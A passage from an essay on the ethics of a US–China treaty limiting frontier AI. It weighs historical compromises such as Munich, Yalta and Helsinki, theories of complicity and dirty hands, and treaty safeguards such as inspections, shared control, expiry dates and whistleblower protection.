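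Whether China's government is inhuman in Margalit's sense is disputed. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies. Margalit uses the word "inhuman" sparingly, and in 2009 he would not apply it to Iran's government, which he opposed. But his definition of a rotten compromise mainly concerns what an agreement establishes or maintains. A limit on training runs does not help maintain detention camps, so it would not be rotten even if a government that signed it ran them.

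The Munich Agreement is Margalit's one exception. He thinks the transfer of territory could have been defensible if a decent German government had asked for it, and that the agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it. Hitler aimed to destroy the idea that all people share a common humanity, and Margalit holds that nobody should make any pact with such a person. Very few people would say that the present leaders in Washington or Beijing have that aim.

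### The alliance with Stalin and the prisoners of Yalta

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Churchill at once took Stalin's side, although he had opposed communism for 25 years. Stalin had by then killed far more people than Hitler. A 2010 review of Margalit's book in The New York Review of Books quotes Margalit's figures of about six million deaths in the famine of 1932–33 and 700,000 in the purge of 1937–38. Margalit nevertheless thinks Churchill was right, because Stalin's ideology kept the idea of shared humanity, in a perverse form, while Hitler's rejected it. The reviewer agrees that Churchill chose correctly but disagrees with Margalit's reason. He argues that Lenin had already denied whole classes of people the protection of morality, so Churchill was choosing the lesser of two radical evils.

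Parties to an AI treaty would have an easier choice in two respects than the Allies had when they joined Stalin against Hitler. They would be cooperating against a danger rather than another regime, so they would not have to decide whose ideology was worse. Each government would also gain only the other's restraint from a mutual limit on AI, whereas the Allies gave Stalin trucks, food and weapons that helped his regime survive.

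Margalit condemns what the same allies agreed to at Yalta in February 1945. They accepted Stalin's rule over Eastern Europe and promised to send Soviet citizens home. The American version of the promise, in WW2DB's *Agreement Relating to POWs and Civilians Liberated by Russians and Americans* (1945), requires each army to keep the other country's liberated citizens in camps until it has handed them over, with no exception for people who refuse to go. It also gives Soviet officials immediate access to the camps and the right to appoint their internal administrators.

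*The Motherland Calls* (Fitzpatrick, 2018) reports that more than four million people had gone back to the Soviet Union by early 1946. Many were glad to go. Others faced labour camps or execution, and some killed themselves when Allied soldiers came to load them onto trucks and trains.

The historian David Carlton makes the best case for the policy in *Living with dictators* (1978). Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, warned colleagues in August 1944 that a refusal would cause serious trouble and make Stalin suspicious. Stalin told Eden that he would be deeply in Britain's debt if Eden could arrange the returns. Britain wanted Stalin to accept a division of Europe that kept Greece out of Soviet hands, and it could not count on American troops staying after the war. Carlton says critics must show that another strategy would have seemed likely to do as well. The historian Max Hastings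 told Laurence Rees that the British were desperate to recover their own prisoners, many of whom the Red Army was freeing.

Margalit replies that there is "not a shred of evidence" that a refusal would have ended the alliance. He also finds no evidence that the Soviets threatened to keep the roughly 25,000 British and American prisoners they held. The Western allies also had a legal reason to refuse in some cases. *Operation Keelhaul*, an article on the forced returns, records the American government's position that a captor should treat prisoners according to the uniform they wore, which would have protected Russians captured in German uniform. Britain had begun sending such men back by force in October 1944, four months before Yalta. Fitzpatrick reports that after early 1946, resistance in the camps and growing revulsion among Western officials reduced the returns to a small number. The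 alliance was already breaking down by then, so the reduction doesn't show that a refusal in 1944 would have been safe.

Necessity is a plausible defence of the returns made while the war lasted and the Red Army held Allied prisoners. It is a poor defence of those that continued into 1947, and no defence of returning émigrés who had never been Soviet citizens and whom the agreement did not cover. Carlton himself has reservations about both these cases. Each clause of an agreement therefore needs its own justification, because a good reason for the alliance did not necessarily justify returning these people.

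### Rawls on decent peoples and outlaw states

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argues that liberal democracies should treat some countries that are not liberal as equals and not press them to become liberal. He calls the peoples of these countries "decent". His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that does not attack its neighbours, respects basic human rights and consults its people through the groups they belong to, though it does not give them an equal vote.

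An outlaw state wages war for its own advantage or violates basic human rights. Liberal and decent peoples may condemn it, put pressure on it and, in grave cases, intervene. But Rawls does not rule out all agreements with such a state. In his 1993 essay "The Law of Peoples", he wrote that law-abiding societies could at best reach a modus vivendi with expansionist outlaw regimes.

China would probably fail Rawls's test of decency, given the detentions in Xinjiang and its treatment of dissidents. Its defenders would answer that the government consults widely and has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and Rawls counts the means of subsistence among basic human rights. The United States doesn't fit neatly into his categories either. Rawls criticises it for helping to overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, and it invaded Iraq in 2003.

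John Rawls's categories may be more useful for deciding how to cooperate than whether to. A liberal government can aim for mutual respect and shared institutions with a decent people. With an outlaw state, it can agree to mutual limits, check that the other side complies, and leave praise for the other's system out of the text, which is all an AI treaty needs.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a finer scale than Margalit's. Aid workers often have to pay or obey armed groups to reach their patients. In a summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who plan and carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, since each is fully responsible for it, while people whose conduct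 has no causal effect on it are less than complicit.

Two British decisions during the war show the difference. In 1943 British spokesmen declined to blame the Soviet Union for the massacre of Polish officers at Katyn, although officials had little doubt that it was guilty. The diplomat Owen O'Malley wrote, in a dispatch Carlton quotes, that Britain had used its good name to cover up the massacre, much as the murderers had used young conifers to cover the graves. The silence was shameful, but it did not help to kill the victims, who were already dead. The soldiers who delivered prisoners to Soviet officers in 1945 did contribute to what happened to them.

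*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) makes a contributor's blame depend on four things: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing knowingly is enough for blame, even if the contributor does not share that purpose.

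They also measure how essential a contribution is, which Lepora and Goodin call its centrality. A wrong may be able to happen in several ways, each with its own probability. The centrality of a contribution is

p<sub>M</sub> / p<sub>N</sub>

where p<sub>N</sub> is the total probability of all the ways and p<sub>M</sub> is the total for those that cannot work without the contribution. Stalin's police could hardly have punished a prisoner in a British camp unless the British handed him over, so the centrality of the handover was close to 1. If a treaty merely left out the subject of Chinese prisons, its centrality to what happened in them would be close to 0.

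Centrality has a weakness as a guide, because a seller can always say that the customer would have found the goods elsewhere. If every seller says so, each one's centrality looks small, so it matters that Lepora and Goodin count it as only one part of the judgement. They still regard complicity as a wrong in itself, but according to the bookseller Schweitzer, they hold that it can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

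### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that an act can be right and still leave the person who does it guilty. In one of his examples, a good candidate promises school building contracts to a dishonest local party boss because that is the only way to win an important election. In another, a new leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are set to explode within 24 hours. Walzer thinks each may be doing what a responsible politician should, but that each also commits a real wrong, and that a politician who felt no guilt about it would be too ready to do it again.

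Walzer compares three views of what such a politician owes. For Machiavelli, success brings glory and people forget the crime. Max Weber's politician suffers inwardly, but decides alone how much suffering is enough. Albert Camus wrote about assassins who accept execution as the punishment for killing a tyrant's official. Walzer prefers the last view, without the executions, because it makes people ask what penalty would fit the wrong. He admits that usually nobody can impose a penalty on a political leader.

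A president who had signed a painful AI compromise could still say openly who had lost by it, offer refuge to some of them, and go on criticising the other government's abuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* reports the philosopher Kai Nielsen's view that a leader who chooses the lesser evil may feel guilty but is not guilty. Walzer's view that such a leader has done wrong has a practical advantage, since a government that admits a concession was wrong is more likely to withdraw it when it is no longer needed.

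Walzer later became much stricter. In his 1977 book on just war and a later essay, he allowed leaders to violate the deepest moral rules only in a supreme emergency, when the survival of a whole community is at stake. He argued that Britain's bombing of German cities met this standard until about the end of 1941, but was simply immoral once the danger had receded. If the threat were close and credible, an uncontrolled AI that could kill everyone would meet the standard more clearly than anything in that war.

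### Whether a treaty makes a bad government legitimate

Margalit accepts that compromise gives some legitimacy to the other side's point of view. He says that Spain would find it harder to recognise the Basque separatists of ETA as negotiating partners than to make any particular concession to them. If the same reasoning applied to China, an American president who signed a treaty with Xi Jinping would be telling the world, including Chinese dissidents, that the Communist Party is an acceptable ruler.

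A treaty can lend legitimacy to an unjust government, which is a serious concern if that government lacks recognition. The United States and China have had full diplomatic relations since 1979 and sit together on the Security Council, so one more treaty would add little to either's legitimacy. By signing, each government acknowledges only that the other can make its country keep a promise. The concern is greater if the agreement gives the two governments a special status, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does by making them the sole members of its Executive Council. Even then, they could exercise powers over AI without endorsing each other's rule at home.

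Recognition can also have effects that the recognised government dislikes. Critics of the Helsinki Final Act said in 1975 that it rewarded Moscow by accepting the borders of Soviet-dominated Europe. The following year, Soviet dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report their government's violations of the Act's human rights promises. The authorities jailed many of its members, and the group disbanded in 1982, but similar groups in other countries kept up the pressure.

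### Speaking for people who never consented

Chinese citizens cannot vote out the leaders who would sign for them. A treaty would still bind the whole country, including later governments.

A government that rules without its people's consent has a much better claim to bind them to restraint than to give up their rights. If Xi promised that no Chinese company would build superintelligence, he would be promising not to impose a danger on 1.4 billion people who never agreed to bear it. They would lose some benefits of better AI, and some would object, but they would have even less say in a race to build it. He would have a much weaker claim to agree to checks that let the police read every engineer's private messages.

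The problem also exists outside China. Americans who oppose a treaty can vote against the president who signed it, but people in other countries and the future generations who would live under its limits cannot. A fixed date for reviewing the agreement would give some of them a chance to object.

### When catastrophe becomes an excuse

Governments have used emergencies to justify internment, torture and war, sometimes on false evidence. The National's *Let's not make a deal* describes Margalit as suspicious of arguments from prudence for this reason, even though he accepts that the West had to side with Stalin. Walzer also warns against leaders who override moral rules too quickly or too often.

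AI is especially open to this abuse because nobody can measure the risk well. A leader who claims a 10% chance of extinction can make almost any concession look small. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that Walzer tends to conflate the death of a community's members with the loss of its way of life. People can survive a foreign occupation, and some communities have later flourished under one. The distinction matters here because advocates of a treaty appeal to the death of everyone, while advocates of a race appeal to the loss of democracy under Chinese domination, and either side could use an emergency to excuse too much.

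The four premises limit the excuse somewhat. They require a leader to show how much a particular concession would lower the risk and what milder terms the negotiators tried. A concession that would itself contribute to torture or slavery could be justified only in a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense, which excludes distant or speculative dangers. These conditions cannot stop a dishonest leader, but they give a legislature or a newspaper specific questions to ask.

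### Whether restraint rewards the less scrupulous

A government that cares deeply about preventing a catastrophe may seem easy to exploit, because a rival can pretend to care less and demand payment for helping to save the rival's own population. Margalit makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which can turn a negotiation into coercion without an open threat.

The best reply to a rival that demands extra concessions is that the rival would die too. If Beijing believes the danger is real, it gains from the agreement itself and has a reason to sign without them. If it doesn't, evidence may persuade it with less sacrifice than concessions would. A government can also strengthen its position by announcing in advance what it will never trade. Margalit notes that negotiators do this by calling something holy, as Egypt's President Sadat did with his country's soil in the Israeli parliament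 in 1977. Margalit adds that this can lead to deadlock and war, so the list should be short.

No tactic removes all the unfairness, because a party with scruples will refuse some profitable deals that a party without them would accept. Inspections can stop the less scrupulous party from profiting by cheating, but they don't make it concede as much as the other in negotiations. An unequal agreement may still be worth accepting if it reduces the danger from AI enough.

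### The same tests from Beijing and from third countries

Chinese officials can apply the argument to the United States. China's government publishes regular reports on American human rights abuses, and its diplomats point to the invasion of Iraq and the torture of prisoners after the September 11 attacks. A Chinese official who thinks America unjust can still accept that a treaty would protect people in both countries and could not work without the country with the strongest models.

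That official would have reason to refuse some terms. If inspection data helped American forces choose targets in China, Beijing could be contributing to attacks on its own citizens. A permanent limit on Chinese chipmaking might seem humiliating in the everyday sense, though not in Margalit's, since it doesn't treat anyone as less than human. The official should also ask whether China could get the same safety with fewer concessions. Waiting until it had better chips might strengthen its bargaining position, but the race would continue while it waited.

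Applying the same test to both sides means that each should judge an agreement by what the agreement does, not that the two are equally unjust. A Chinese official and an American official could both find a clause acceptable while each thought the other's government was much worse.

Margalit said in 2009 that most rotten compromises are made at a third party's expense. Czechoslovak delegates went to Munich in 1938, but the four powers did not let them take part or even present their case. If Washington reduced its support for Taiwan to get Beijing's signature on an AI treaty, the agreement would again harm people who had no part in negotiating it. A country such as Brazil or India might face a milder version of this, in which it had to accept limits that two powerful governments had written or lose its supply of chips. Margalit thinks an agreement can still be a compromise when an outsider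 forces the parties to make one, provided they can negotiate the terms. By that standard, the treaty would be a compromise for these countries only if they had a real chance to change the text before they signed it.

### Four invented cases

An incident hotline, like the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, is the easiest compromise to justify. Each government gives up a little secrecy and contributes to no wrong. The hotline would lower the danger only modestly, but that is enough to justify such a small concession. Even an outlaw state would be a suitable partner. The two governments' alerts should not name employees who reported a problem, because naming them could put them in danger.

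A mutual limit on compute, with inspections, requires much larger concessions. The United States would give up much of its lead, and the agreement would not address domestic repression. Police in both countries could go on using the AI systems they already have, but the limit would not help them do so, so it satisfies the condition on grave wrongs. Most of the argument is about whether inspectors could detect cheating and whether the danger is great enough to justify the loss of better AI. For someone who thinks the danger is substantial and the inspections would work, the other government's injustice is not a good reason to refuse.

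The decision about chips is harder. Suppose Washington offers China 200,000 advanced chips a year as long as China keeps to the limit, knowing that some might be used for surveillance of Uyghurs. Washington does not share that purpose, but it would be knowingly contributing to a very grave wrong. Say there is a 30% chance that the police will build a new surveillance system with American chips, and that otherwise they will use Chinese ones. The centrality of the American sale is then 0.3. If the chips stayed in monitored data centres that the police could not use, and the chance that the system depended on them fell to 5%, the centrality would be 0.05.

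Unrestricted chip sales fail the test, because a less harmful offer is available. Washington could sell computing time in a monitored centre in a third country, or lower its tariffs, and Beijing might accept either. If Beijing would accept only chips, selling them with strict controls on who used them could be justified in exchange for a treaty that greatly lowered the danger. Washington would still bear some responsibility for any surveillance that resulted. American companies already sell China some advanced chips under licence, for money alone, so it would be odd to object only when China offered safety in return.

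In the last case, a Chinese engineer discovers a secret training run, reports it to the inspectors and flees to Canada. The treaty requires every party to return people who have taken secret information about AI abroad. This clause closely resembles the duty to return escaped slaves and the handovers agreed at Yalta. If Canada returned the engineer, the centrality of its act would be close to 1, since China could not imprison the engineer without it. If the engineer faced torture, returning them would also violate the UN Convention against Torture, which binds both China and the United States.

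China might reasonably worry that a thief could pose as a whistleblower. The United States made a similar complaint in 2013, when it asked Hong Kong to arrest Edward Snowden, who had revealed secret American surveillance programmes. Hong Kong let him leave. A panel from several countries could address this concern by questioning the engineer in Canada and returning any stolen files, but not the engineer, to China. The same protection should cover an American who fled to China with evidence of American cheating.

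Margalit's exception and Walzer's emergency might both permit the terrible choice of returning one engineer if that were the only way for Canada to save a treaty that protected everyone. But it is hard to imagine that the facts would ever support this choice. A duty to return informants would frighten other engineers into silence, and the treaty would lose one of its few ways to find hidden projects. A government that threatened to leave unless it got the engineer back would also give the other parties a strong reason to think the engineer's report was true.

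## What an agreement should not concede, and the harm it could do

A government negotiating with a rival it considers unjust has to choose what to ask for. It could use linkage, for example by refusing to sign an AI agreement until the rival frees political prisoners or stops censoring the press. The United States tried linkage against the Soviet Union in 1974, but the next year it joined an agreement that handled human rights quite differently.

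### Trade in return for emigration

In 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a "diploma tax" on educated people who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews hoping to reach Israel. Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union* describes the tax as meant to stop a brain drain. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which President Gerald Ford signed in January 1975. The amendment denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

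The threat of the amendment may have worked better than the amendment itself. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment, and Jewish emigration peaked at almost 35,000 that year. Once the amendment had passed, the Soviets issued fewer exit visas, according to the Carnegie Council. JTA, a Jewish news agency, counts only 13,221 emigrants in the year after it passed.

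The amendment was probably not the only cause, since emigration had already fallen to about 20,000 in 1974. Congress had also capped credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, while Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* reports that the Soviet Union then repudiated its trade agreement with the United States, which left Moscow with less to gain from allowing emigration.

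The same article credits the amendment with later surges in emigration, which came when the Soviet government again wanted trade. Others think emigration followed the general state of relations. Neither explanation fits all the figures. Emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979 while relations were getting worse, fell below 1,000 in 1986, and passed 200,000 in 1990, after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Richard Perle, who helped draft the amendment, defended it on other grounds. At an event described in the Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations*, he said it had "a galvanizing effect on millions of Soviet citizens", who saw that people in the West would stand with them.

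The United States later tried linkage with China. In May 1993 President Bill Clinton made the next renewal of China's normal tariffs depend on progress on human rights. China made little progress, American companies feared losing the market, and a year later Clinton renewed the tariffs and dropped the condition.

### Rights inside a security agreement

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which thirty-five states negotiated over about three years, put human rights into the same text as the security terms. The Soviet Union got a promise that nobody would change Europe's borders by force, but according to American Diplomacy (2014), it had to accept language on human rights and on the freer movement of people, ideas and information. Many Americans of East European descent opposed the deal. President Ford answered that the United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states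 and was not doing so by signing.

The governments of Eastern Europe published the Final Act at home, so their citizens could quote it back to them. The Center for History and New Media links the Act to the rise of Charter 77, a human rights movement in Czechoslovakia. Dissidents compiled dossiers of violations, which Western governments could raise at the review meetings the Act had set up. But *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) describes how repression worsened the monitoring groups' prospects after the first of these meetings, in Belgrade in 1977–78.

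The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the commitment to human rights "contributed significantly to the demise of Communism" (quoted in Smith 2015). Badalassi and Snyder report in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* that many historians think the Helsinki process influenced the end of the Cold War, although some dissent. Henry Kissinger, who had been sceptical of the Final Act as secretary of state, eventually withdrew his criticisms, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*. The effect of the Final Act is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's reforms or the failing Soviet economy. It probably gave dissidents a useful tool, which became powerful only when a Soviet leader was no longer willing to crush them.

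Helsinki seems to have achieved more than Jackson-Vanik partly because its terms were easier to accept. Jackson-Vanik made trade conditional on a visible change of policy, which a proud government could refuse. The Final Act required only a promise, which Soviet leaders expected to have little effect. China's leaders know that dissidents in the Soviet bloc went on to invoke that promise against their governments, and Beijing would be much more careful about signing such language today. In 2008 Chinese dissidents published Charter 08, modelled on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77, and the authorities sentenced one of its main authors, Liu Xiaobo, to eleven years in prison.

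### Whether silence about rights is a concession

Linkage works best when the government making the demand can withhold something that the other government wants more than it does. The United States could do without Soviet trade fairly easily, but if it refused to sign an AI safety agreement, Americans would face the same catastrophe as the Chinese. Beijing would therefore have good reason to doubt that Washington would carry out a threat to refuse. Linkage also invites counter-demands. If Washington can demand the release of prisoners, Beijing can demand an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, and a dispute over either could leave both countries without limits on AI.

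People who oppose a narrow agreement argue that a government has the most leverage before it signs. Afterwards it may soften its criticism of the other signatories for fear of losing the treaty, much as British officials declined to blame their Soviet ally for the massacre at Katyn. If an AI agreement does not mention surveillance, people could also conclude that governments regard surveillance as acceptable.

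This is a good reason to word a safety agreement carefully, but a weaker reason to refuse one. A government that signs a narrow treaty can still condemn the other party's abuses, and it should not give up that freedom. Negotiators should reject any promise to stay silent about human rights, any recognition of a disputed territorial claim, and any definition of safety that includes political censorship. They could also add a sentence like Ford's, stating that the agreement implies no approval of a party's conduct at home. A government that wants more can seek it in separate talks, whose failure would not end the limits on AI.

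### Monitoring used against citizens and companies

A treaty could make repression easier even if none of its terms concern it. Scher and colleagues admit that centralising chips, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers could all help an authoritarian government. A list of everyone able to advance frontier AI would help inspectors, but it would also help police who wanted to stop those people from travelling or to threaten their families. Records from a monitored data centre could reveal which newspapers or opposition groups rent computing power there.

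Democracies could misuse these powers too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems for purposes such as surveillance and predictive policing. It treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that technology can support under any kind of government, and lists "symbolic safeguards" among the warning signs. A privacy office would be a symbolic safeguard if it could not see the inspection records or stop their use.

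Controls on research can reach people who threaten nobody, as the history of encryption shows. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government classed encryption as a military item until 1996, and that over the decades it has imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on patent applications in the field. Encryption helps criminals hide, but it also protects bank customers and dissidents. The research controls in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could spread in the same way, because the body that administers them can change the definition of restricted research.

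The draft also allows lighter inspection of data centres that matter to national security. This protects military secrets and makes the treaty easier to sign, but an intelligence agency that spies on citizens might then face less scrutiny than a university. Companies worry that a government that helps decide which training runs go ahead could delay those of a company that had criticised it, and call the delay a safety review.

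Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny. They argue that if someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects one project to win decisively. But someone who expects several companies and countries to stay close in capability would not expect any single owner to have such power, and would see the treaty's own powers as the larger danger.

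### Frozen power and a captured laboratory

Limits on AI could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when they take effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that it allowed the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

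An unequal distribution of power becomes permanent only if nobody can correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), discussing concentrated power in general, argues that anyone who predicts lasting disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction fail. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country could still resist the other, and American voters could still replace their government. Chinese citizens cannot replace theirs, with or without a treaty. Smaller countries would have the weakest means of correction because they could neither outvote the two governments nor build their own chips.

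A joint laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would concentrate far more power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that a successful joint project could become powerful relative to any of its member states, which gives governments a reason not to create one. The most obvious threat to the laboratory would be its host country. If its computers were in Nevada, American soldiers could occupy the building within hours. Engineers loyal to one government could also train a model to secretly obey that government.

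The members could share control over running the models. Suppose five governments each hold a digital key. If the system needs all five keys, no government can use it alone, but any one can shut it down. If it needs three, the work can continue when two governments object, but three could take control together. Dividing the keys would not help much if soldiers seized computers that already held the model's weights in readable form.

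### Bostrom's case for strong global governance

Some people think civilisation may need much stronger controls than any AI treaty now proposes. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people have no way to un-invent a technology.

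Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. They require plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people. Threatening punishment would not stop those who were willing to die, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

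He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people have many different motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

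If the danger were bombs that anyone could make, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept the bomb-makers. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. If the danger came instead from states with a strong incentive to strike first, the world would need an authority able to restrain states, because domestic surveillance would not be enough. Some dangers would need both. He adds that governments might have to build these systems in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days while a treaty takes years.

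Bostrom concedes that such an authority would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology took hold there, the authority might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh this risk. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

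An agreement on frontier AI can be much less intrusive than Bostrom's surveillance system, because inspectors can count large groups of chips without watching anyone's home. This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Someone who rejects both that monitoring and the limits on research that they propose has to hope that defences improve in time.

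### Caplan's case against it

The economist Bryan Caplan takes the opposite view in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lost a war after twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

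He argues that a totalitarian system survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. Contact with freer and richer countries weakens their belief, but a regime that cuts off contact falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no outside world to envy or fear. Writing for the Cato Institute, the law professor Ilya Somin adds that people harmed by a world government could not leave it for another country.

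Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for creating a world government, and that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that his estimate is much too high because few tyrannies would be permanent. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, but is unsure how to weigh cooperation against that risk.

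Caplan's argument is strong against a world government with its own army and police, but much weaker against a treaty that limits training runs. The United States and China would remain separate countries with different systems, so people in each could still compare their lives with those in the other. A race might be worse by his own reasoning, since a decisive winner could become the world's only power. He also feared any technology that helped dictators with succession. An AI that faithfully carried out a dead ruler's wishes would do that, and a ban on superintelligence would make such an AI harder to build.

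### Weighing extinction against tyranny

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much risk of tyranny an agreement could justify. Let a be the amount by which it cuts the chance of human extinction, and t the amount by which it raises the chance of a lasting global tyranny. Extinction loses all of the future's value, and tyranny loses a share L of it. The agreement is worth having if

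a > L × t, or t < a/L

If an agreement cuts the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, and tyranny would destroy 60% of the future's value, the agreement is worth having only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than about 8.3 points (5/0.6).

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Share of value lost to tyranny | Rise in the chance of tyranny that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 60% | 8.3 points |
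| 5 points | 100% | 5 points |
| 5 points | 10% | 50 points |
| 1 point | 60% | 1.7 points |

If Caplan's 5% were right and an agreement doubled it, the extra 5 points would be acceptable in the first row but far too much in the last. A ban would also delay useful technology. If that delay did as much harm as one point of extinction risk, the limit in the first row would fall from 8.3 points to 6.7. If Scher and colleagues are right that their treaty would make tyranny less likely, t is negative and the agreement passes easily.

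None of these inputs comes from a record of similar events. The chance of extinction is a matter of judgement, and the change that one particular treaty would make is even harder to estimate. People may also bend one estimate to fit another. Someone who wants a treaty can easily find reasons to think that extinction is likely and tyranny unlikely, and an opponent can do the reverse.

The share of value lost to tyranny depends largely on whether people later recover from it. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who distinguishes a tyranny that destroys almost all of humanity's potential from a dark age after which people recover. An estimated loss of 60% could mean a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second. Some people would put the loss above 100%, because they think endless torture would be worse than extinction.

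Others reject the method itself. Critics in the study of existential risk object that anyone who measures "the future's value" has already decided whose values count. People who think of freedom as a right would add that making one person safer cannot justify enslaving another, whatever the percentages. The method also has a practical danger, because a tiny change in a probability no one can measure could seem to justify almost any policy once the whole future is at stake.

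These objections are good reasons not to base the decision to sign on the calculation. It is more useful for comparing versions of the same treaty. With L at 60%, a safeguard that lowers the chance of tyranny by 2 points is worth having if it raises the chance of extinction by less than 1.2 points.

### What each safeguard would cost

Narrow scope is the simplest protection. A treaty can list the activities it covers and forbid governments from using its powers for anything else. This makes the treaty somewhat less effective, because a new way of building AI with few chips might fall outside the list. The better remedy is to let the parties add activities through a published formal amendment, rather than let officials redefine the list.

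Shared control of inspection data would weaken an agreement only slightly. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before a monitoring system can operate, and each official sees only what a decision requires. An inspector might learn that a training run exceeded the limit without learning who rented the chips. Investigations would be slower, and the technology might fail. If only the US and Chinese governments had to give permission, the arrangement would protect each from the other, but it would not protect citizens if the two agreed to trade information about dissidents. Requiring permission from a third party as well, such as a panel of judges from other countries, would make that harder.

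Expiry dates have much greater drawbacks. Finke recommends that limits on AI end after five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax them. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would keep a temporary emergency from becoming permanent rule. But Finke acknowledges the usual weakness of a fixed term, that developers could spend it preparing to race. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier.

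A treaty could reduce this drawback by setting different expiry terms for different provisions. The limits on training could continue until the parties agreed to relax them, while the powers most open to abuse, such as compulsory interviews, would lapse every two years unless each country's legislature renewed them. Renewal can become routine, though. The US Congress put an expiry date on a major foreign surveillance law in 2008, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

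Voting rules involve a similar choice, because a veto protects each major power from the others but can also block inspections and keep outdated restrictions in place. Different decisions could have different rules. Giving the council a new power could require every member's consent, while a smaller group could end an old one. Inspections could go ahead unless most of the council objected. This would strengthen enforcement, although the United States and China would be reluctant to give up their vetoes.

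A right to withdraw is the best protection against an authority that nobody can remove, but it also does the most to weaken an agreement. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and he wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement begins building one. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

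A country could build a data centre in four months, but one that left with thousands of chips already installed could immediately start a training run that the agreement forbids. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prevent this by making the country give up its large clusters first, but the right to leave would then be nearly worthless to a country trying to escape an abusive authority. A compromise would be to keep a departing country's chips under inspection for a year, then release them if an independent panel found that the other members had seriously abused their powers.

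Protecting people who report violations does not weaken an agreement, because inspectors need witnesses who are not afraid to talk. The protection should cover an engineer who reveals that the police are using inspection records to find protesters, as well as one who reveals a secret training run. Informants need to be able to report to a panel that neither government controls, because an official who is misusing the treaty's powers may also be the one who receives complaints. The protection will be weakest in countries without independent courts, where the local police can stop an engineer from reaching the panel.
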